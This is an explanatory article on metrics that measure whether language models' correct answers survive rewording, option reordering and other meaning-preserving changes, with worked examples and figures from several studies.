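# Robust-accuracy metrics: separating stable from fragile correct answers in language models

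## What makes a correct answer stable or fragile?

A language model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning. Robust-accuracy metrics measure how many of a model's correct answers hold up when the question changes in ways that should not matter. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly answered "Greek" to a factual question. A second model then reworded the question twice, and Qwen2.5-3B answered "film" to one version and "English" to the other.

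A small change in wording can cause this. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two unfinished sentences, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The television series ran on Showtime, so both sentences have the same correct ending. The model in their illustration completed them differently, so at most one of its answers was right.

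An item is one benchmark question with a fixed correct answer. A variant is a version of the item that changes the wording, option order, examples, format or language but keeps the same correct answer. An item's perturbation set consists of the original and all the variants that a study tests. A model's correct answer to the original is stable if the model also answers every tested variant correctly, and fragile if it gets at least one wrong.

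Whether an answer counts as stable therefore always depends on what researchers tested. "Greek" would have counted as stable if Yu and colleagues had tested only wordings that the model could handle. Instead, they trained their rewording model with a reward for provoking errors. Their example shows that fragile correct answers exist, but it is poor evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

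### Scoring an answer

A benchmark is a set of items with an answer key. A model's accuracy is the fraction of items it answers correctly according to the key. Original accuracy is the model's accuracy on the benchmark's own wording, and it is nearly always the figure developers publish. The scoring method determines what counts as a response, and three methods are common.

In multiple-choice scoring, the model picks one option from a list. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) instructs the model to write its final choice after a set phrase, so that a program can find it without misreading the rest of the output. This makes grading trivial, but a model that guesses at random will still get about a quarter of four-option items right.

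In free-form scoring the model writes its own answer, and the evaluator has to decide whether, for example, "0.25" matches "1/4" in the answer key. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) convert equivalent numbers to one form for mathematics questions. For factual questions they use four language models as judges, and accept a label only if at least three of them agree, including both OpenAI judges. The labels are correct, incorrect and not attempted, which is for abstention, when a response declines to answer. The third label matters for fragility because a model can lose a correct answer without asserting anything false. In another case from Yu and colleagues, a rewording changed the correct answer "spanish" to "unknown". They count that as an error, whereas a three-label scheme would count it as not attempted.

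Log-likelihood scoring does without a written answer. The evaluator takes each candidate answer *a* to a question *q* and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens (words or pieces of words):

log P(*a* | *q*) = Σₜ log P(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The candidate with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues similarly ranked a fixed list of possible answers for each type of fact. Without the list, their models tended to fill the gap with words such as "tv", which make a plausible sentence but don't name a network. They point out that the restriction makes the task easier. It also rules out abstention, since one candidate always comes top, however low its total.

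Six benchmarks recur in the research on stability:

- MMLU: four-option questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine.
- ARC: multiple-choice science questions from school examinations (no relation to the ARC-AGI puzzles).
- SimpleQA: short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer, for free-form response.
- TruthfulQA: questions to which a popular misconception suggests a false answer.
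- GSM8K: school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH-500: 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection.

The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached an original accuracy of 38.3% on SimpleQA and 94.0% on GSM8K.

### Why studies of wording fix the decoding

A model does not output an answer directly. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule then selects one. Greedy decoding selects the most probable token each time, so that the same input gives the same output, at least in principle. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, makes the draw more or less adventurous. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

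*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

and as *T* falls towards zero the top token takes nearly all of the probability, which amounts to greedy decoding.

With sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so running each of two wordings once would not show whether the wording or the sampling had made the difference. For this reason, Yu and colleagues switch sampling off for the model under test, but leave it on for the model that writes the rewordings, where they want variety. Choi and Faghih and colleagues also decode deterministically.

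Greedy decoding can make a small change in probability look like a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Greek", a probability of 0.42 and "English" 0.40, and a rewording swaps the two figures. The greedy answer changes from right to wrong, although under sampling the chance of a correct answer falls only from 42% to 40%. A fragile correct answer may therefore come from a near-tie that a slight change reverses or from a large shift in the model's probabilities, and a single greedy answer per variant does not show which.

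Yu and colleagues measured this margin in a few cases. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into token probabilities, then computed the difference between the log-probabilities of the first tokens of the correct and wrong answers. The original question and its rewording gave similar differences in the early and middle layers, but in the later layers the original moved towards the correct answer and the rewording towards the wrong one. They present this as a diagnosis of where the failure appears and do not claim to have found its cause. Surface features of the questions did not explain much either, since the rewordings that led to errors overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity with those that did not.

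### The kinds of change

Researchers have varied many things besides the question's wording. The table shows six kinds of change applied to one invented question, "What is the capital of Australia?", for which the correct answer is Canberra.

| Kind of change | What the evaluator alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The words or syntax of the question | "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" |
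| Option order | The sequence of the choices | Canberra moves from option B to option D |
| Few-shot order | The sequence of the solved examples that precede the question | The worked example on France comes after the one on Japan instead of before it |
| Format | Labels, spacing and punctuation | "Question:" becomes "Q –" |
| Language | The language of the item | "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?" |
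| Irrelevant context | Material with no bearing on the answer | "My sister moved to Sydney last year. What is the capital of Australia?" |

"Few-shot" means showing the model a few solved examples before the real question. Reordering the answer options also changes the correct letter, so the evaluator has to update the answer key.

These changes differ in how reliably they preserve the correct answer. Reordering the options preserves it unless one of them is "all of the above", but paraphrasing is less reliable. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) illustrates the relation between a person and their birthplace with the patterns "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]". The two usually have the same completion, but someone whose parents left the city a week after the birth might well be originally from somewhere else, and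 a model that gave two different places for that person would not be wrong.

A study can also combine several kinds of change. Choi gives each question in three wordings, the original and one rewording each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and pairs each wording with eight random orders of the options, for 24 responses per item. He calls a model "perfectly correct" on a wording only if it picks the right option under all eight orders, so that a model doesn't get credit for understanding a question when it was right only because of where the option was listed.

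### From invariance tests to ParaRel

When software testers have no independent record of a program's correct output, they can alter the inputs and check how the outputs relate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language models with a testing method called CheckList. In one of its three types of test, the invariance test, the tester alters an input in a way that preserves its label and expects the same prediction. For example, a system that classifies a customer's message as a complaint should still do so after the tester replaces Chicago with Dallas or introduces a typing error.

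An invariance test takes little effort because it needs no answer key, but without one it cannot detect a system that is wrong every time. Elazar and colleagues used an answer key to test whether a model that completes a factual sentence correctly also completes its paraphrases correctly. Their resource, ParaRel, covers 38 relations, such as the one between a person and a birthplace, with 328 sentence patterns (2 to 20 per relation). The patterns came from earlier datasets, a search of Wikipedia and the annotators' own knowledge of English, and two further experts corrected them. When graduate students judged a sample, they agreed in 95.5% of cases that the patterns were paraphrases.

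For the main test, the researchers kept only relations with a single right answer. They excluded the relation of sharing a border, for example, because a model that names Albania as Greece's neighbor in one wording and Bulgaria in another is right both times. They then measured consistency and correctness separately. A relation with *n* patterns yields *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of patterns for each subject, and consistency is the share of pairs on which the model's two answers match. Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

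BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that fills gaps in sentences, was correct on 48.1% of facts in the original pattern, but on only 29.5% was it correct in every pattern. The ratio of these figures implies that nearly two fifths of the model's correct answers were fragile, though this is approximate because both are averages over relations. For 65.7% of facts, at least one pattern produced the right answer, so some facts that the model missed in the original pattern were answered correctly in another. Its answers matched on 61.1% of pairs of patterns overall, compared with 65.2% for facts it got right at least once and 48.1% for facts it never got right. Being able to produce the right answer in some pattern evidently helps consistency, though about a third of the pairs for those facts still disagreed.

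### Headline scores and knowledge

BERT-large is very weak by present standards, so its figures are a poor guide to current models, but newer models show a similar pattern. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave a range of newer models each multiple-choice question in six wordings. On average, the models gave more than one answer to about 15% to 30% of questions. That figure includes switches from one wrong option to another, so it does not measure how many correct answers were fragile. Faghih and colleagues come closer to measuring this. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of items correctly in the original wording but only 25.0% correctly in every wording they tried, so about a third of its original score was fragile. Whether that proportion holds for other models, benchmarks and kinds of change has to be tested,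 as does how much of it comes from faulty variants or faulty grading.

A second question, which counting alone cannot settle, is whether a fragile correct answer is knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Under a common research practice, this model knows the capital of Germany because one successful wording is enough. Other researchers require success on every paraphrase.

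Faghih and colleagues defend the generous reading as a measure of what a model has stored, though not of what it can reliably use. They argue that a free-form question has so many possible wrong answers that a model would hardly ever hit the right one by chance. This is persuasive for a question about an obscure date, but much less so when there are few plausible answers. For example, a model that always answered "English" to questions asking for a language would often be right.

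Philosophers have long worried about beliefs that are true by luck. In a well-known case retold by Fierro and colleagues, a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows it. One proposal is that his belief fails the safety condition (unrelated to AI safety). Under this condition, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

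## How is robust accuracy defined, and how do the metrics differ?

Once a model has answered every variant of every item, the evaluator has a grid of right and wrong answers. Each metric condenses the grid into one number, and the numbers can differ widely. Take an invented test of five items with four variants each, where C is a correct answer and W a wrong one:

| Item | Original | Second variant | Third variant | Fourth variant |
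|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | C | C | W |
| 3 | C | W | W | W |
| 4 | W | C | C | C |
| 5 | W | W | W | W |

Let *N* be the number of items and *m* the number of variants per item, including the original. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant *j* of item *i* correctly and 0 if it answers wrongly or abstains, where *j* = 0 is the original. The minimum of *c*ᵢⱼ across an item's variants is 1 only if the model answers all of them correctly, and the maximum is 1 if it answers at least one correctly.

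| Metric | Formula | What it measures | Five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ₀ | How often the model is right in the benchmark's own wording | 60% |
| Mean variant accuracy | (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*m*) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | How often it is right on a variant drawn at random | 55% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | (1/*N*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ = 1 if the most frequent answer to item *i* is correct | How often it would be right if it answered every variant and kept its commonest answer | 60% |
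| Strict accuracy | (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | How many items it gets right whatever the variant | 20% |
| Any-variant accuracy | (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | How many items it can get right in some variant | 80% |
| Retention rate | Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ₀ | How many of its original correct answers are stable | 33% |

Original accuracy and majority-vote accuracy are both 60%, even though item 3 was right in the original and is wrong by majority, while item 4 was wrong in the original and is right by majority. The two totals alone therefore don't show that the changes affected the model. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which scored 28.8% on TruthfulQA by either count, although its original and majority labels differed on 17% of items.

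Strict accuracy and the retention rate have the same numerator but can rank models differently. Suppose one model has an original accuracy of 10% and a strict accuracy of 8%, while another has 90% and 63%. The second model answers far more items correctly on every variant, but it keeps only 70% of its original correct answers, while the first keeps 80%. Strict accuracy is more useful for choosing a model for general use, and the retention rate is more useful for judging whether an answer already known to be correct depended on the wording of the question.

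Mean variant accuracy averages within each item before averaging across items, so every item counts equally. This matters when items have different numbers of variants. Faghih and colleagues, for example, discard paraphrases that fail their checks and keep an average of 8.44 per item for GSM8K. If they had pooled all responses instead, the questions that are easiest to paraphrase would have had the most weight. Majority voting needs a rule for ties, since an item with two correct and two wrong answers has no majority.

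### What the arithmetic guarantees

If the perturbation set includes the original, strict accuracy cannot exceed original accuracy, because an item that is right on every variant is right in the original. Likewise, original accuracy cannot exceed any-variant accuracy:

strict ≤ original ≤ any-variant

Mean variant accuracy and majority-vote accuracy also lie between strict and any-variant accuracy if the evaluator computes all four on the same set. Original, mean and majority-vote accuracy have no fixed order.

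The guarantee fails if the evaluator leaves out the original wording, because item 3 would then count towards original accuracy but not any-variant accuracy. Faghih and colleagues include the original in their definitions, but judging by their published figures, they seem to have left it out of the any-variant score. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA items correctly in the original wording, and 20.4% of the remaining 61.7% correctly in at least one paraphrase. Any-variant accuracy should therefore be 38.3 + 0.204 × 61.7 = 50.9%, but they report 49.2%. The 1.7-point difference would be items that GPT-4.1 got right only in the original wording.

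The difference between any-variant and strict accuracy is the share of items with at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer. In the invented test it is 80% − 20% = 60%, which is items 2, 3 and 4. Faghih and colleagues call this difference the reliability gap. Calculating it can also reveal errors in published results. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, they report an any-variant accuracy of 96.5% but give strict accuracy as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another, so the gap is either 26.5 or 9.3 points. They also report that GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 25.9% of the items it had originally got right and 36.2% of those it had originally got wrong, which makes 26.5% of all items. This matches the first gap, so 70.0% is the better supported strict score, although their overall figure for items with more than one label, 15.05%, matches neither gap.

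Knowing the accuracy on each variant separately is not enough to work out strict accuracy. Suppose a model scores 95% on each of four variants. If it fails on the same items every time, strict accuracy is also 95%. If it fails on different items each time, the failures add up to 20% of the items and strict accuracy is only 80%. In general, where *a*ⱼ is the accuracy on variant *j*,

1 − Σⱼ (1 − *a*ⱼ) ≤ strict ≤ minⱼ *a*ⱼ

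A benchmark report that gives only the average score per wording therefore leaves a wide range open.

Accuracy also limits how often a model's answers to two versions of a question set can agree. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) points out that agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the versions. If accuracy is 90% on one version and 70% on the other, the answers can match on at most 80% of items. If accuracy on one version is 100%, agreement equals the accuracy on the other and adds no information.

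### Measures of instability

Unlike the metrics so far, which count correct answers, measures of instability count changed answers. The simplest is Faghih and colleagues' mismatch rate, the share of items on which the original answer and the majority answer have different labels. In the invented test, it is 40% because the labels differ on items 3 and 4.

"Flip rate" has several meanings. Faghih and colleagues use it for two conditional probabilities: the chance that the majority answer is wrong given that the original was correct (one in three here), and the chance that the majority answer is correct given that the original was wrong (one in two). Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, use a stricter rule for multiple-choice questions. They rotate the options so that each one appears in every position, match the model's letters to the content of the options, and count an item as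 flipped unless the model chose the same content every time. Their rule gives a flip rate of at least 60% on the five items, and 80% if the four wrong answers to item 5 were not all the same.

The same grid yields a flip rate of 33%, 50%, 60% or 80%, depending on the definition and on what the wrong answers were. One minus the retention rate would be 67%, which matches none of these. The 33% and 67% figures differ because of item 2, which was right in the original and by majority but failed once.

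Other measures take into account how evenly the answers divide. Let *p*ᵢ(*l*) be the share of responses to item *i* that have label *l*, where a label may be "correct", a particular number or a chosen option. Faghih and colleagues average three quantities over all items:

- Pairwise disagreement, 1 − Σₗ *p*ᵢ(*l*)², is the probability that two responses drawn at random have different labels.
- Mode share, maxₗ *p*ᵢ(*l*), is the share of responses that have the most frequent label.
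- Normalised entropy, −Σₗ *p*ᵢ(*l*) log *p*ᵢ(*l*) divided by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, rises as responses spread over more labels and do so more evenly.

When the responses to an item split three to one, as on item 2, pairwise disagreement is 0.375 and mode share is 0.75. Normalised entropy is about 0.41 if the divisor is log 4, for the four responses. Items 3 and 4 get the same values, although the model was mostly wrong on item 3 and mostly right on item 4, because none of the three measures depends on which label is correct.

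Small values of pairwise disagreement and normalised entropy may represent more instability than they appear to. Pairwise disagreement allows the same response to be drawn twice, which lowers the result. Item 2 has six pairs of distinct responses, three of which disagree, so ParaRel's way of counting would give 0.5 instead of 0.375. On its scale of 0 to 1, normalised entropy cannot exceed 0.5 when four responses contain only two labels, even if the answers split evenly.

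*Explain-Query-Test*, by Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), uses a cruder measure, the Answer Consistency Score. It depends only on the number of different answers, *u*, among the *m* responses to a question:

score = 1 − (*u* − 1)/*m*

The paper gives the minimum score as 0, for a model that never repeats an answer. But in that case *u* = *m* and the formula gives 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for the four wordings tested. This makes average scores look high. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, averaged 0.85. A question with two different answers loses 0.25 points and one with four loses 0.75, so the model could have changed its answer on anywhere from 20% to 60% of questions.

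The choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of formula. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, had an original accuracy of 0.0% on SimpleQA but a mismatch rate of 9.1%. It had no correct answers to lose, and mostly switched between giving a wrong answer and abstaining. On the mathematics questions in MATH-500, LLaMA-3 8B had a pairwise disagreement of 0.11 when answers were labeled only "correct" or "incorrect", but 0.45 when each different number counted as a separate label. Much of its instability consisted of replacing one wrong number with another, which is evidence about how the model reasons but not about how many of its correct answers are fragile.

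### XParaCon and RStd

Two further measures use the standard deviation. XParaCon, from Choi, starts with a model's accuracy on each of an item's three wordings, computed over eight orders of the options. If *s*ᵢ is the standard deviation of these three accuracies for item *i*, then

XParaCon = −log₂ ((1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ)

Suppose a model answers an item correctly under all eight orders in two wordings and under four of the eight in the third. The accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. If every item were like this, XParaCon would be about 2.1. XParaCon rises by one point each time the average standard deviation halves.

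The formula does not penalise wrong answers, so a model can score high without being accurate. An item has a spread of zero if the model gets it wrong in every wording, or if the model gets it right under exactly four of the eight orders in each wording. On Choi's mathematics questions, Mistral-7B scored 2.73 with an accuracy of 34.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.92 with an accuracy of 73.8%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Llama, because Choi built the benchmark from items on which that model had been perfectly correct in some wordings but not in others.

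RStd measures whether a model favours certain positions in a list of options. Let *r*ₚ be the recall at position *p*, meaning how often the model picks the correct option when it stands at that position, and *r̄* the average over the four positions. Then

RStd = √((1/4) Σₚ (*r*ₚ − *r̄*)²)

An RStd of zero means that the model does equally well wherever the correct option is placed, but its answers to individual items can still change with position. If a model misses the first of four items only when the correct option is at A, the second only when it is at B, and so on, recall is 75% at every position and RStd is zero, although every item flips. Hanna and Feng found a milder case of this with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. When they told the model to reason before answering, RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

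They compute RStd over all rotations, so that each question contributes once to every position. With a single fixed order, the questions whose answer is A differ from those whose answer is D, and one group may be harder. For example, in one of their methods the model sees one option at a time and rates it from 0 to 100. Position can't affect these ratings, yet the method still produced an RStd of 3.2 for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU. This is partly because 41 questions had a correct answer such as "all of the above", which makes no sense in isolation, and 37 of these answers were at D. Without those questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%, close to the 83.5% to 86.6% at the other positions.

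### Two meanings of "consistent accuracy"

A score that combines consistency with correctness can mean the share of all items that are both consistent and correct, which is strict accuracy. It can also mean accuracy among consistent items, the share of consistent items that are correct. The two are related by

strict accuracy = accuracy among consistent items × share of items that are consistent

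In the invented test, strict accuracy is 20%. If the four wrong answers to item 5 are identical, items 1 and 5 are consistent, and accuracy among consistent items is 50%. If they differ, only item 1 is consistent, and the figure rises to 100%. A model's accuracy among consistent items can therefore improve just because its errors become less consistent.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, report a "consistent accuracy" whose rule depends on the task. In judging tasks, where the model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, they use strict accuracy: they show each pair in both orders and count it only if the model is right both times. For questions with four options, they use majority-vote accuracy, testing all 24 orders and counting an item if the model's most frequent choice is correct. Their "consistency"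 also depends on the task. It is the share of pairs that get the same choice in both orders for judging tasks, and the average mode share for four-option questions.

Because of the change of rule, "consistent accuracy" can exceed mean variant accuracy, which a strict score cannot do. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B has a consistent accuracy of 78.9% and a mean variant accuracy of 73.0%. Dividing consistent accuracy by consistency gives the accuracy among consistent items for the judging tasks, but the result is not meaningful for the multiple-choice tasks.

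The judging results show how much a mean can hide. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses, the same Llama model made the same choice in both orders for only 25.2% of pairs and was right both times for 22.2%. Its accuracy among consistent pairs was therefore about 88%. Its mean accuracy was 59.6%, which sounds like a modest improvement on tossing a coin. But a judge that changes its choice when the order changes is right in exactly one of the two orders, so every inconsistent pair adds half a point to the average:

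22.2 + (100 − 25.2)/2 = 59.6

Over 60% of the model's apparent accuracy thus came from pairs on which it contradicted itself.

On JudgeBench, another set of paired responses, the model's consistent answers were mostly wrong. It was consistent on 34.8% of pairs but right both times on only 6.1%, so it was right on about 18% of the consistent pairs. If it had been right exactly once on every inconsistent pair, its mean accuracy would have been 38.7%. The reported mean is 35.0%, so some responses presumably named neither option.

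### Guessers and the model that always answers "A"

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with no knowledge would get. The table gives the expected scores of four such models on questions with four options and four variants each, assuming the correct answers are spread evenly over the option letters.

| Model | Mean variant accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-variant accuracy | Items with the same choice throughout |
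|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh on every variant | 25% | 0.4% | 68% | 1.6% |
| Guesses once per item and keeps to that option | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Always answers "A", tested on paraphrases with the options in fixed order | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Always answers "A", tested on all four rotations of the options | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first row shows the results expected from guessing. The chance of guessing all four variants correctly is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, and the chance of guessing at least one correctly is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. With eight variants, any-variant accuracy would be about 90%.

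These figures are strong evidence against treating any-variant accuracy as a measure of "latent knowledge" on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing scores 68%, and the model that always answers "A" gets a perfect score under rotation, because the rotation eventually moves the correct option to A. Faghih and colleagues interpret the metric this way only for free-form answers, where the risk from guessing depends on the number of plausible answers. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, a guesser's any-variant accuracy over eight variants would be only 0.8%, but with two candidates it would reach 94% over just four. The appropriate baseline is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* is the number of variants and *p* is the chance of guessing correctly on one attempt, which varies greatly between questions.

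Strict accuracy gives little credit to a model that guesses afresh on each paraphrase, but it gives full credit for a correct guess that the model repeats every time. The second model in the table has learned nothing about any of the questions, but a quarter of its answers are correct and all of those are stable. A language model could behave this way, with a retention rate of 100%, if it had learned an arbitrary association between a topic and an answer that every paraphrase triggered.

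The scores of the model that always answers "A" depend on how the evaluator changes the question. Paraphrasing never changes its answer, so its flip rate and entropy are zero and its retention rate is 100%. When the evaluator rotates the options, every item flips, strict accuracy and retention fall to zero, and RStd rises to about 43 percentage points because recall is 100% at A and zero elsewhere. A consistency score computed on letters would still be perfect, since the letter stays the same while the content of the answer changes.

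When a model judges two responses in both orders, choosing by coin toss would give a strict accuracy of 25% and a consistency of 50%. Llama's strict accuracy on MT-Bench was 22.2%, slightly below chance, even though its mean accuracy was above chance, because its choice changed with the order of the responses far more often than it would by chance.

Real systems come close to these extremes. Hanna and Feng tested a method in which the model writes an answer without seeing the options, and a program then looks for the option with the most similar text. The order of the options cannot affect the result, so the flip rate is zero. Yet accuracy on MMLU was 37% to 47% across four models, compared with 59% to 84% when the same models chose from the list. Some of the loss arose because the method left 14% to 20% of the questions unscored, and these counted as errors.

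*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) uses the term "reliably wrong" for models that are consistent but inaccurate, such as Google's Gemma 2. Among the small models tested on medical questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5% depending on the dataset.

Consistency and accuracy tend to rise together among stronger models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.79 between them for larger models, but −0.51 for smaller ones. Some of the positive correlation follows from arithmetic. A model that scores 95% on each of the study's six wordings must be right on all six for at least 70% of the items, and therefore consistent on them. A score of 40% on each wording doesn't guarantee any such consistency, and if a model with that score is highly consistent,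 most of its repeated answers must be wrong.

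## How often does rewording a question change a correct answer?

When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, GPT-4.1 failed on at least one paraphrase for nearly a quarter of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with the third already noted for SimpleQA. If an answer counts as fragile only when most paraphrases fail, the shares fall to about one in seventeen on TruthfulQA and one in nine on SimpleQA. Less accurate models have a larger share of fragile answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, fails on at least one paraphrase for over half of the TruthfulQA questions it originally answered correctly.

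These figures come from tests of 13 models, the newest from 2025: four from OpenAI, two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers drew random samples of 1,129 items from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, sometimes following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" and sometimes adopting a formal, casual or other tone. The researchers dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, and any that failed two automatic checks of meaning. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they did not look for wordings that would cause errors, so their results are better evidence about ordinary rewording. They consider the figures a lower bound, since real users phrase questions in more varied ways. That is plausible, but any faulty paraphrases that passed the checks would make rewording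 seem to change answers more often than it does.

Average scores changed little. Mean variant accuracy was never more than 7.3 points from original accuracy, and usually within 5. Qwen-3 1.7B had the largest difference, falling from 80.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500. Individual answers changed much more, as the table shows for four models. Its last two columns give the study's two flip rates, which use the majority label. "Correct answers lost" is a share of the originally correct items, and "other items gained" is a share of the rest.

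| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-variant accuracy | Correct answers lost | Other items gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 31.0% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| SimpleQA, Llama-3 8B | 3.5% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
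| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 56.6% | 40.2% | 72.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 44.1% | 75.5% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3 8B | 28.8% | 13.1% | 51.0% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

On SimpleQA, the retention rate is about 65% for GPT-4.1 but 38% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the year before. On TruthfulQA, the rates are much closer, at 77% and 71%. The SimpleQA rates for Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 8B are imprecise because each is based on only about 40 correct answers.

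Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47.6% of items received more than one label across their wordings. That maximum, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, is probably too low, for the same reason as GPT-4.1's figure on that benchmark. The study's separate rates imply about 65%.

### Abstentions

A high mismatch rate on SimpleQA or TruthfulQA can overstate the change in correct answers, because the labels for these benchmarks include abstention. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA, but only about half of those mismatches involved a correct answer. In the rest, the model switched between a wrong answer and an abstention. Qwen-3 0.6B had the highest rate of all, 23.3% on MATH-500. These mismatches were all changes between right and wrong, since the mathematics benchmarks have no abstention label, but the rate is based on only 129 scored items.

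Rewording also made some models abstain more often. GPT-4o abstained on 55.8% of SimpleQA items in the original wording and on 65.6% by majority label. Its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 18.1%, and its share of correct answers also fell. This suggests that many of its lost correct answers became abstentions, although the totals alone don't prove it. The flip rate counts a correct answer that became an abstention the same as one that became wrong.

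Faghih and colleagues also asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, hoping to recover answers that the original wording had failed to elicit. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, and the researchers conclude that the method partly recovers latent knowledge. But much of the improvement may come from guessing more often, since the same six models also abstained less, while GPT-4o abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 provides better evidence for the method, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by only 0.2.

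### Why gains and losses cancel

GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, yet its majority-vote accuracy was 38.4%, almost the same as its original accuracy of 38.3%. If *a* is the original accuracy, *l* the share of correct answers lost and *g* the share of other items gained, the change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

GPT-4.1 gained 0.617 × 7.2 = 4.4 points and lost 0.383 × 11.3 = 4.3 points. Nearly 9% of all items changed between correct and not correct, but the total score changed by only 0.1 points. Llama-3 8B's score on TruthfulQA was likewise unchanged because it gained about 6.1 points and lost about 6.1.

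We should expect this close balance if the benchmark's wording is typical of the acceptable wordings. Suppose a model answers item *i* correctly in a proportion *p*ᵢ of all acceptable wordings, and that the original and the paraphrase are two random draws from them. The probability that the model gets the original right and the paraphrase wrong is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and the probability of the reverse is the same. The expected change in accuracy is therefore zero, however unstable the answers are. The expected share of items that change between right and wrong is the average of 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

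Suppose a model answers 100 items, getting 60 right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording and 20 right in half of the wordings. Its expected accuracy is 70% with any wording. Switching from one wording to another will, on average, turn five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers right. A second model that gets 70 items right in every wording and the rest wrong has the same expected accuracy but no fragile answers, so comparing average scores cannot distinguish the two models.

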